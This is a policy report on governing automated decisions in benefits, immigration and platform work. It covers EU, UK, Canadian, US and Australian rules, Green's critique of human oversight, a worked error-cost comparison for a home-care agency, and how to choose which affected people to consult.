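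The AP calculated the fine from Uber's turnover, so the amount is a poor measure of how many people the software harmed. PPC Land puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion. The GDPR caps the fine at 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed roughly 1.85%.

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the total value of announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge. Drivers receive nothing from the fine, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

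### What platform workers gain

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive would forbid what the AP says Uber did, regardless of the drivers' contracts. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, so even a brief suspension for suspected fraud would need a human decision. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

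It also requires much more consultation than the GDPR. Under Article 8, a platform that carries out a data protection impact assessment must seek the views of the people who work through it and their representatives, whereas the GDPR requires consultation only "where appropriate". The platform must also give the finished assessment to workers' representatives.

Article 13 adds a duty to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems, or to change their use substantially. The representatives can bring in an expert of their choice, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. Representatives may need this help because they can know which drivers were unfairly suspended but not what to ask about the model that caused the suspensions.

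After launch, the platform must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may mean modifying or discontinuing the system.

Workers' representatives have no veto, because EU law defines consultation as an exchange of views and a dialogue. The duty to consult before introducing a system covers workers with an employment relationship. Self-employed drivers have narrower rights, so a dispute over whether a platform's drivers are employees also affects who must be consulted.

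### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. Systems used for decisions about people are classed as high-risk mainly under Annex III, whose list includes systems for public benefits and services, recruitment, the management of workers and credit scoring. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires that the software "infers" how to generate its outputs. Robodebt's averaging followed rules that people had written, so it would probably fall outside the Act.

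The Act does not generally forbid a deployer to leave a high-risk decision to a machine. It requires arrangements for human oversight and gives people some rights against the deployer. These are the provisions that matter most here:

| Article | Main requirement or right | Applies to Annex III systems from |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Providers must design systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and can disregard, override or stop them | 2 December 2027 |
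| 26 | Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers must assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |
| 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority | 2 August 2026 |
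| 86 | A person adversely affected by a significant decision may ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

The three duties were also due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force only days earlier, on 27 July, and postponed them by 16 months. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the new date for Annex III systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. *AI Omnibus*, by ECNL, a civil-society organisation that opposed the delay, warns that providers of non-compliant systems are likely to rush them to market in the meantime.

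According to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rights to complain and to an explanation still apply from the Act's general starting date. For now, they may be of limited use. Article 86 covers decisions based on high-risk systems, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that it has nothing to explain yet. Someone who wants an explanation before then should also rely on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision.

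Article 27 does not require deployers to consult affected people about the impact assessment. Deployers must describe the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if those risks materialise, including how people can complain. Recital 96 says that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, including representatives of groups likely to be affected, independent experts and civil-society organisations, but it is part of the Act's preamble and has no binding force of its own.

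Employers have a firmer duty, but only to inform. Article 26 requires them to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Act expressly allows member states to keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers. German works councils, for example, have a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

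The Omnibus also made the impact assessment easier to complete. Deployers may now include parts of their data protection impact assessment or refer to it, and the EU's AI Office is to develop a template questionnaire, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the home-care agency has already interviewed applicants for its data protection assessment, it can reuse their answers, but the second assessment can also have the same gap if the agency decided then that consultation was not appropriate. Deployers send the results to a market surveillance authority. *Risk Assessments*, by the US privacy organisation EPIC, warns that assessments can turn into "an ineffective box-checking exercise" unless the public can see at least a summary.

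A less noticed amendment, the new Article 4a, could help affected groups. To find out whether wrong refusals fall disproportionately on a minority, the agency may need to know which applicants belong to it, but the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity. Article 4a allows deployers to use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Other data must be insufficient for the purpose, and the deployer must tightly control access and delete the data afterwards. So a deployer can no longer simply say that data protection law prevents it from counting errors by ethnic group. But the article does not require deployers to look for bias.

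### The British gap

The United Kingdom has moved from generally prohibiting automated decisions towards permitting them with safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that companies can now base automated decisions on their own legitimate interests, which EU law does not allow. The firm adds that this would not necessarily have made Uber's process legal in the UK. Article 22B keeps tighter conditions for sensitive data, which would matter to a home-care agency that uses health records.

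Article 22C has required safeguards for significant, solely automated decisions since 5 February 2026. People must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and Article 22D lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful.

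Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards end as soon as a person is meaningfully involved, even if the AI strongly influences the outcome. An applicant whom the agency's system refuses automatically could demand that a human look at the case. If a caseworker has already looked and missed the error, the applicant loses the Article 22C rights, even if caseworkers rarely catch errors. This article may therefore give people no right to a second look where they most need one.

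Huq proposes to fill part of this gap with an older duty from English public law. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, the education secretary had ordered a council to carry out a school reform without finding out whether the council's alternative was workable. The House of Lords asked whether he had taken reasonable steps to obtain the information he needed. Huq argues that an authority that relies substantially on an AI recommendation must inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the individual case.

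That would give the tests of human review some legal weight, since an agency that had never checked its system's error rate would find it harder to defend a refusal. But the standard is lenient. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts this is enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority depends on a system, the more central the system's reliability becomes to a rational decision. So far this is only an argument about what courts should do.

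The UK has kept the GDPR's duty to seek people's views "where appropriate" before a system is launched. Article 22C lets applicants make representations about decisions in their own cases, but it does not give them a say in whether the agency should use the system.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the role of humans on how much harm a system could do. Federal departments answer a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. In 2025, a system at Level I or II could decide without direct human involvement, but a person had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

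The questionnaire also asks which groups inside and outside government the department has consulted. The answers count towards a mitigation score, so consultation seems to earn points but not to be required for launch. Suppose a system scores 55% of the maximum for impact, which puts it in Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the impact score, which brings it below 50% and into Level II. Consultation could therefore help a department remove the human decision-maker, even if the people consulted wanted to keep one.

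In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets rules for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies may use AI to make such decisions, but they must test it before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, provide suitable human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet these minimum practices, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of them for a particular use.

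The memorandum also tells agencies to seek feedback from "end users and the public", whereas the Biden administration memorandum it replaced referred to "affected communities and the public". The change may matter because the end user of a benefits system is often the official who operates it. An agency could interview its own staff and publish a notice for general comment without speaking to anyone whose benefit the system had stopped.

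### Bills that widen automation

New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill, due for its first reading on 29 May 2026, would allow automated decisions on "any and all" benefit matters, according to the Green Party (2026). The party opposes the bill and cites Robodebt as a warning, so its description may understate any safeguards in the bill. Its social development spokesperson, Ricardo Menéndez March, argues that a computer cannot judge whether the rules fit a family's situation and that this is a caseworker's job.

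In Australia, a 2026 bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities, would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". iTnews reports that these are decisions that involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The bill therefore goes well beyond automating decisions with a single right answer, such as whether someone has reached pension age. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warns that it would also make automated decisions harder to review. If he is right, participants in the scheme would find it harder to get errors corrected, even though the decisions would be more open to dispute.

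Meanwhile, the Australian government has asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework to make automated decisions in federal agencies fair, accurate and transparent. The Robodebt Royal Commission called for better rules in 2023. If the framework comes after the disability bill, it would have to regulate powers that agencies already hold.

It would also have to deal with agencies that do not reveal what they automate. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a study of the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to use automated decision-making. Only four disclosed that they used it, and they did not clearly explain how. Nine others mentioned it without confirming any use. A disability organisation that wanted to comment on automated decision-making at one of the remaining ten would first have to find out whether the agency used it.

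## Deciding whether to delegate the decision

Suppose the home-care agency's review has failed its test and the law lets the agency choose what to do next. It could return the decision to its caseworkers, repair the review, let the system grant care but never refuse it, or automate everything and rely on appeals and monitoring. It could also try one of these on a small scale first. The easiest course is to carry on as before, since every letter already has a caseworker's name on it, but the agency would then be paying for a review that makes its decisions worse.

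### The options at the home-care agency

The table compares five arrangements for the agency's 20,000 applications a year. It assumes that caseworkers who decide without seeing the system's output take 45 minutes per case and have a 7% error rate, both for applicants who are entitled to care and for those who are not. A weak review takes three minutes, catches 20% of errors and overturns 2% of correct outputs. A wrong refusal again counts as five times as harmful as a wrong grant. The hours exclude time spent on appeals.

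| Arrangement | Wrong refusals | Wrong grants | All errors | Weighted harm | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 3,400 | 0 |
| Weak review of every output | 792 | 388 | 1,180 | 4,348 | 1,000 |
| Weak review of refusals only | 480 | 468 | 948 | 2,868 | 200 |
| Caseworkers alone | 1,134 | 266 | 1,400 | 5,936 | 15,000 |
| Automatic grants, caseworkers decide would-be refusals | 42 | 638 | 680 | 848 | 3,000 |

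The last arrangement does best because it uses the system only for grants, 2.5% of which are wrong, and has caseworkers decide the cases the system would refuse, since 15% of its refusals are wrong. An entitled person is now refused care only if the system and a caseworker both get the case wrong, which happens to 42 of the 600 people the system alone would have wrongly refused. This arrangement also produces more wrong grants, because someone who isn't entitled now gets care if either the system or the caseworker makes a mistake.

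The 7% is the weakest assumption. Cases the system would refuse are probably harder than average, so caseworkers may do worse on them. They would still make fewer errors than the system if they got less than 15% of these cases wrong. But above about 14%, the three-minute review of refusals would produce fewer errors in a fifteenth of the time.

The system and the caseworkers may also make the same mistakes. If the form leaves out an applicant's falls at night, a caseworker who reads only the form will miss them too. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 40% of the 600 entitled people and make mistakes in only 2% of the other 3,400 cases. Total errors rise only from 680 to 708, but the number of entitled people who go without care rises from 42 to 240, and the weighted harm nearly doubles to 1,668.

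An error count is therefore a poor measure of harm. It records a wrongful refusal as one case among thousands, but Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026), an opinion piece about a South African benefit, points out that such a refusal can mean going to bed without food. Weighting the errors helps only somewhat. If every wrongful refusal gets a weight of five, a person who cannot get out of bed alone counts the same as one who loses an hour of cleaning. The weight also ignores how long each error lasts and whether the errors fall mostly on one group. Wrong grants can also hurt people, if the budget is fixed and another applicant has to wait.

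### Keeping the decision human or repairing the review

The best reason to leave the decision with caseworkers is that they can ask questions. They can ring the daughter, notice that an applicant is too proud to admit she needs help, and deal with situations the form's designers didn't foresee. But at 45 minutes a case, the agency would need nine or ten full-time caseworkers, and it has five. Unless it hires more, applicants will wait longer or caseworkers will hurry, and then the 7% is no longer realistic.

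An agency that rejects a system can still change its present process. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) notes that agencies have many other ways to reform. For example, the home-care agency could improve its form or have a second caseworker check refusals.

Repairing the review is attractive because the agency keeps both its system and its staff. Green suggests having people decide before they see the output, and giving them useful information instead of a recommendation. He considers it an open empirical question how much these changes can achieve. He is sceptical partly because judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one's own, and because training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

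To match the last arrangement's total of 680 errors, a repaired review of every output at the agency would have to correct far more errors than it introduced. If caseworkers still overturned 2% of correct outputs, they would have to catch 70% of the system's errors, up from 20%. That seems a lot to expect from a new screen and a training day. But repair is worth testing if the agency has already found a specific cause of the poor review, for instance that caseworkers decide well until they see the system's output.

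### Automating only favourable outcomes

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses software to approve parts of routine applications and leaves refusals to officers. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026) describes how this works for visitor visas. Since 2018 the department has used models to sort applications from China and India, and in January 2022 it added a model for all other countries. The models automatically approve the eligibility part of some straightforward applications. An officer then decides whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision.

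According to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, the software also makes the final approval decision in a few programmes, using rules that officers developed. It does this for some electronic travel authorisations and some applications under a temporary measure for Ukrainians. IRCC says that none of its systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

This limits the damage a wrong output can do, but it doesn't guarantee that officers decide the remaining cases independently. An officer who knows that the software approves easy cases can infer that it found a problem with the one on her desk. IRCC teaches officers that they should not refuse an application merely because a tool did not approve it. The home-care agency could also add 1,000 randomly chosen cases that the system would have granted, unmarked, to the caseworkers' 4,000. This would take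 another 750 hours a year, but the caseworkers could no longer assume that the system would have refused everyone they saw. They would also be checking a sample of the system's grants, about 25 of which would be wrong.

People whom the software doesn't approve may also have to wait longer. IRCC argues that automation frees officers to concentrate on complex applications, which is plausible if the officers stay. At the home-care agency, deciding would-be refusals takes 3,000 of the caseworkers' 8,000 hours. If the agency then cut its staff from five to two and one of them fell ill, the backlog would consist entirely of people the system had not approved. If members of a minority are less likely to get an automatic grant, they would wait longer even if every final decision were fair. The agency should therefore compare both waiting times and errors by group.

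In *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), Das, Tamura and colleagues compared the Canadian department's impact assessment for visitor visas with thousands of posts from immigration forums on Reddit. Applicants whom officers refused, or who waited for months, often had no way of knowing whether automated sorting had affected their case, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. People who post on these forums are probably more frustrated than the average applicant, but their complaint is about missing information, and satisfied applicants would not have that information either.

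IRCC also has a tool that looks for patterns in past cases of confirmed fraud and flags new applications that may need further verification. IRCC does not show the tool's output directly to the officers who decide those cases, which should reduce the risk that they refuse someone because of a flag. Extra verification is still a burden on applicants, so a deployer that claims to automate only favourable outcomes should count flags and delays as unfavourable.

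### Full automation, appeals and trials

Full automation is the cheapest option and usually the fastest, and sometimes speed matters a great deal. South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, when the pandemic had left many people with no income. Daily Maverick's *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (2026) reports that an official of the social security agency, Sassa, told investigators the agency had to reach as many people as possible during a lockdown without human contact. Sassa could hardly have interviewed millions of applicants under those conditions.

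Regulations in April 2022 made the emergency arrangement more permanent. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that people could apply only online, and that software checked their income against bank accounts and government databases. In many cases the software's decision was final. Any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received on someone else's behalf. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government put the target group at about 18.3 million. People's circumstances and the rules had also changed, so the fall does not show how many refusals were wrong.

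Buhle Sibya had received R350 a month since 2021. In January 2023 she lost the payment because the bank check showed additional income. She told the High Court that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial. The government called bank verification one of its most effective and accurate methods. It may well be accurate about whether money arrived, but it doesn't show what the money was for, which Sibya could easily have explained.

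Appeals are supposed to correct such mistakes. The groups that brought the case claim that database errors wrongly excluded 33% of applicants and that 99% of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The two percentages may refer to different people. But if a third of those who appealed had been wrongly refused, a process that upheld only 1% of appeals would correct at most about 3% of those errors. An appeal that repeats the same bank check will reach the same result.

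In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional. The government appealed, which suspended the ruling. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by late November, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. About eight million people now receive the payment.

A strong appeals process would let people explain their case to someone who can consider new evidence and change the result, and existing payments would continue in the meantime. But it would help only people who appeal. If the home-care agency automated everything and a tenth of the 600 people it wrongly refused appealed and won, 540 would still go without care. 93% of the 600 would have to appeal and win to reduce the wrong refusals to 42, the number under the last arrangement.

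A limited trial lets a deployer find such problems while they affect fewer people. Canada's immigration department tested automatic approval of low-risk visa applications from China in 2017 and began using the method for all applications from that country a year later, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* on the lawyer's blog Meurrens on Immigration.

The agency could start even more cautiously, by running the system for three months without using its outputs. Caseworkers would decide all 5,000 applications as usual, and a panel would re-examine a sample. On the earlier figures, the system would have marked about 1,000 applicants for refusal, 150 of them wrongly, and nobody would have lost care because of it. A live trial makes sense only after that. The agency should then assign applications to the system at random, so that it can compare the results with those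 of the ordinary process, and set an end date, because trials that seem to go well often become permanent.

The same question is more pressing for AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions by themselves, such as collecting records, writing to an applicant and changing a payment. If an agent takes an action every two seconds and a person needs three minutes to check one, checking them all would take 90 reviewers per agent. The deployer therefore has to decide in advance which actions the agent may take without asking. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend that people monitor low-risk systems and intervene only when something goes wrong, but be actively involved in riskier ones, which they acknowledge can cause delays. Monitoring afterwards is of little use if an action cannot be undone. An agent could read files and draft letters freely,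 for instance, but should have to wait for a caseworker before it stops anyone's care.

### Green's critique and proposal

Kandikatla and Radeljić's approach relies on human involvement to protect people where the risk is high. Green argues that governments have assumed human involvement provides this protection without checking that it does. He collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms from around the world. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare.

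Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green objects that a deployer can avoid such a rule with almost any human involvement. Many of these documents also let people ask for human intervention afterwards, but by then the decision has already harmed them, and many people lack the knowledge or means to ask.

Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion, usually by stressing that officials may override the algorithm. But Green argues that people tend to use this power badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them.

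The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" human input, which none defines precisely. Green finds three common elements. Reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information rather than depend on the output. He responds that reviewers often disagree in the wrong cases, that explanations can increase their trust in wrong recommendations, and that people give more weight to the factors an algorithm highlights without noticing.

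Green's second criticism, which follows from this, is that oversight policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested within two years, reasoning that judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if judges are not allowed to let it change a sentence, but letting it do so causes the problem the court was worried about.

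Oversight also shifts blame to the people operating the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the software companies blamed the police who used it. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the people who chose to buy and use it more responsible than the detective. He adds that even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust system acceptable, and might make it harder to oppose.

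Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages, at least for high-stakes decisions, rather than a ban on all government algorithms or their use without reviewers. In the first stage, an agency must justify the system in a written report. The agency first checks whether the use crosses a red line, such as police facial recognition, which Green would ban however accurate it became. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. Trustworthiness requires rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and access to the code, the training data and the development process.

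| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, alone or nearly so | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must show by experiment that this improves decisions. Green suggests starting with laypeople, who are cheaper to recruit, and then testing the officials who will do the work. The agency also needs a plan to monitor reviewers after launch, for instance by tracking whether their overrides differ by race.

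In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and cannot use the system until the public or a democratically accountable body approves it. Green's model for local governments is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. City departments must report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and obtain the city council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and justifies its final version in light of them.

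### Objections to the proposal

Green's statement that the "vast majority" of research shows people cannot oversee algorithms is somewhat stronger than his survey supports. The 41 documents he surveyed show what governments ask of reviewers. The evidence on how reviewers perform comes from separate studies, many of them experiments or studies of American courts. He mentions as an exception the child-protection screeners in Allegheny County, who caught many wrong scores. But his proposal depends only on the weaker claim that nobody should assume oversight works in a given office without testing it, and the evidence for that is strong.

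A more serious difficulty is that unaided officials make errors too. Green's default is that people decide until an agency has shown that the algorithm helps, yet he acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. At the home-care agency, that default would mean 1,400 errors a year. Amsterdam's caseworkers also often investigated people who had done nothing wrong. If an agency has to prove the quality of its new system but not of its present process, it could go on making avoidable mistakes indefinitely. Green's experiments would compare the two, but only once somebody proposes a system. It would be better to require the agency to publish its current error rate whether or not anyone has proposed one.

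Whether delay harms or protects people depends on how good the system is. If the agency stopped having caseworkers decide every case, and instead let the system grant care automatically and left refusals to humans, it would avoid 1,092 wrong refusals a year, or 91 a month. A six-month approval process would therefore leave 546 more people without care they were entitled to. But Robodebt was a bad system, and a few months spent on testing and public approval might have prevented it.

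Since nobody knows beforehand which kind of system they have, the agency should test it during the approval process without using its outputs. In an emergency, a government could allow a system to pay people automatically for a fixed period and require full approval before it becomes permanent. South Africa could have done this in 2022, two years after the first lockdown.

Cost seems the weakest of these objections for an agency of this size. Having two people independently decide 200 cases would take 300 hours, or 2% of the time needed to decide every application by hand. A small town that buys the same software might struggle to afford those hours. Towns could share tests of the software itself, but Green's evidence suggests that reviewers' behaviour depends on local details, so each town would still need a small test of its own staff.

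Democratic approval may also fail to protect the people a system harms. Elected ministers defended Robodebt, and a city council may approve a fraud detector that burdens an unpopular minority. Notice-and-comment is even weaker, because the agency must respond to comments but makes the decision itself. Green's second stage makes officials answerable to voters, most of whom are not applicants, so an agency that wants the agreement of affected groups must seek it separately.

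### Whether some decisions should stay with people

Some critics think whole categories of decisions are unsuitable for algorithms. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to systems that predict what an individual will do and use the prediction to decide how to treat that person. They examined eight such applications and found that all of them shared the same flaws, which were hard to fix technically. They would therefore treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws.

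These systems often predict something other than what the official needs to know. COMPAS predicts arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. The Allegheny tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, which is not quite the same as whether the child is in danger. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) offers questions for checking for such mismatches before anyone builds the tool. Even a correct prediction may not settle the decision. An employment office can know that someone will probably stay unemployed without knowing whether a training course would help.

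Predictions are also hard to contest. A woman accused of having undeclared income can produce a bank statement, but a defendant cannot prove that he won't be arrested next year. He can correct wrong data about his past, which may change the score, but if the data are right he has few other ways to challenge the prediction.

Defenders of prediction can reply that officials make predictions too. A judge who refuses bail because a defendant seems likely to flee is relying on an untested forecast that may depend on the defendant's appearance. This reply is good where the decision requires a forecast, as in child protection, but much weaker where the deployer has another option, such as offering the training course to everyone who asks or drawing lots for the places. The case against prediction hardly applies to the home-care agency, which mostly needs to establish what help people need now.

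Another argument is that people have a claim to a human who hears their side, can change the result and has to justify it. Green cites the view that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual questions. Defenders of automation value consistency, because two applicants with the same needs should get the same hours of care whichever caseworker they see. They can also point to lower measured error and to speed, which matters to someone who cannot wash without help. These advantages are real, and a rule that always required a person would lose them even where people decide worse.

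But when a consistent system is wrong, it makes the same mistake for everyone in the same position. Australia's aged care tool failed to treat some people with motor neurone disease as urgent, and different assessors would probably have recognised some of those cases. Once someone notices such a mistake, though, it can be easier to correct in one system than in the habits of many officials.

Both sides can accept much of the last arrangement in the table. Someone who receives the care she asked for has little need to explain herself to a human first, so granting it automatically does not undermine her claim to be heard. The two sides still disagree about refusals. If the system made errors in 2% of its refusals and caseworkers in 7% of the same cases, having caseworkers decide would add 200 errors among 4,000 applicants. The agency might then let the system propose refusals but give each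 applicant a hearing before a refusal takes effect. The hearing would not satisfy the claim to be heard if the official could only read out the result, as in Australian aged care.

### Judging a particular decision

Four considerations seem more useful here than a general rule for or against delegation: how severe a mistake is, whether the deployer can reverse it, how easily people can appeal, and how good the present process is. A wrong refusal of home care is severe. The agency can start care later, but it cannot undo a fall that happened in the meantime. Applicants are often ill or exhausted, so many will not appeal. These are reasons not to let the system refuse anyone, and its 15% error rate on refusals is another.

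But if caseworkers got 20% of the would-be refusals wrong, automating the grants and having caseworkers decide the rest would produce 1,200 errors, more than the system alone. The agency should then find out why its caseworkers make so many errors before it gives them the harder cases. Full automation may be fine for a reminder letter or a bus pass renewal, even if the system makes more errors than a person would, because a phone call can correct a mistake the same day.

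For home care, the available figures support letting the system grant applications automatically and having caseworkers decide the ones it would refuse, starting with a trial. This recommendation depends on the 7% error rate, which the agency can measure, and on how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong grant, which it cannot establish from its files. If the agency considered the two errors equally bad, caseworkers alone would still come last, but the gap between the best arrangement and the system alone would shrink from a factor of four to about one and a half.

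## Choosing who takes part

The home-care agency has to ask people how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong grant, and the answer will depend on whom it asks. Someone who already receives care may worry most that a fixed budget will run out. Someone the agency wrongly refused last winter will probably think a weight of five is far too low.

According to *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), work on participatory AI often focuses more on how people take part than on who they are. Kim, Balloli and colleagues examined 37 participatory AI projects in *RelAItionship Building* (2025) and found that the projects tended to recruit a system's users (at the agency, the caseworkers) or the people who created its data.

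### Mapping the people affected

The agency should start its map from the decision rather than the software and trace the consequences. Applicants come first, but they are not one group, because people who got care, were refused, are still waiting or gave up halfway through the form have seen different parts of the process.

Families and carers have their own interests as well as their own knowledge. A daughter may want her mother to get more hours of care so that she can go back to work, while the mother may want fewer strangers in the house. The agency should ask both, and not let the daughter answer for her mother just because she is easier to reach.

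Care workers can also be affected when no one has made a decision about them. Gilman describes Nancy Morrell, whom the US Medicaid programme pays to look after her disabled sister. Since 2021 she has had to record her location, activities and hours in an app. She could not access the app for several weeks, her pay came late, and clocking in and out up to four times a day disrupted her sister's care. Federal law required states to seek "stakeholder input" on such apps but did not define the term, and labour and disability advocates were left out.

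The agency's caseworkers should be included too, since they know which parts of the form applicants misunderstand. But some of them may lose their jobs to automation, so they have their own reasons to like or dislike a system and should not stand in for applicants.

The people easiest to miss are those who are entitled to care but don't receive it. Under the weak review of every output, the agency wrongly refuses 792 people a year. Suppose that another 4,000 are entitled but never apply, because they haven't heard of the service, can't manage the form or are afraid of what an assessor might report. A list of current clients would then omit 4,792 of the 20,200 entitled people, or 24%. A list of applicants would include the 792 but not the 4,000, who may be best able to explain what is wrong with the form.

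An agency that contacts everyone in the same way will miss people, even if it has a good list. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 survey of residents' views on public algorithms, in which researchers e-mailed members of a research registry. About a fifth of the registry had no e-mail address, and these members tended to be older, less educated and African American. The researchers weighted the answers by age, ethnicity, education and other characteristics to correct for this. Weighting helps only if an older person without e-mail would have answered much like one with it, which is doubtful in a survey about algorithms.

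To find people who never applied, the agency has to go through others who meet them, such as district nurses, pharmacists and hospital discharge staff, or knock on doors. Allegheny County's *All In Allegheny Survey Methodology* describes a general community survey from 2024 that the county offered online and on paper and translated into nine languages. Three community organisations canvassed door to door at public housing sites to reach residents such surveys usually miss.

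Some gaps in participation will remain. One researcher told Kim and colleagues that including a certain group might have added years to the study because of the approvals required. The researcher later regretted leaving the group out and thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

### Four ways of choosing participants

| Method | Whom it reaches | Whose interests it may serve | Main cost |
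|---|---|---|---|
| Standing client council | People with long experience of the service and time for regular meetings | Long-term clients, or the deployer if it appoints the members | Permanent staff support |
| Organisations that speak for a group | Their members and the people who come to them for help | The organisation, including its funding and contracts | Fees for the organisation's time |
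| Random selection with quotas | People who would never volunteer, if they are on the list | Whichever groups the quotas favour | Many invitations, and teaching newcomers |
| Open call | People with strong views and free time | The best organised | Little, unless staff go out and canvass |

Members of a standing council, such as Amsterdam's Participation Council, can remember what officials promised three years ago and need little introduction to the service, though they may have forgotten what it is like to apply for the first time. A council may not be cheap, even if its members are volunteers. Oakland, California, has a Privacy Advisory Commission that reviews the city's surveillance technology. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) attributes the commission's difficulties partly to its nine volunteers having no full-time staff to get information from city departments.

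Most of the recruitment that Kim and colleagues found went through organisations. A good organisation already has the trust of people who would ignore a letter from the agency, and it can speak about hundreds of cases, while an applicant knows only her own. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a municipal system called Avola, researchers chose ombudsmen and civil society organisations as the outside participants because both understood how such systems affect citizens.

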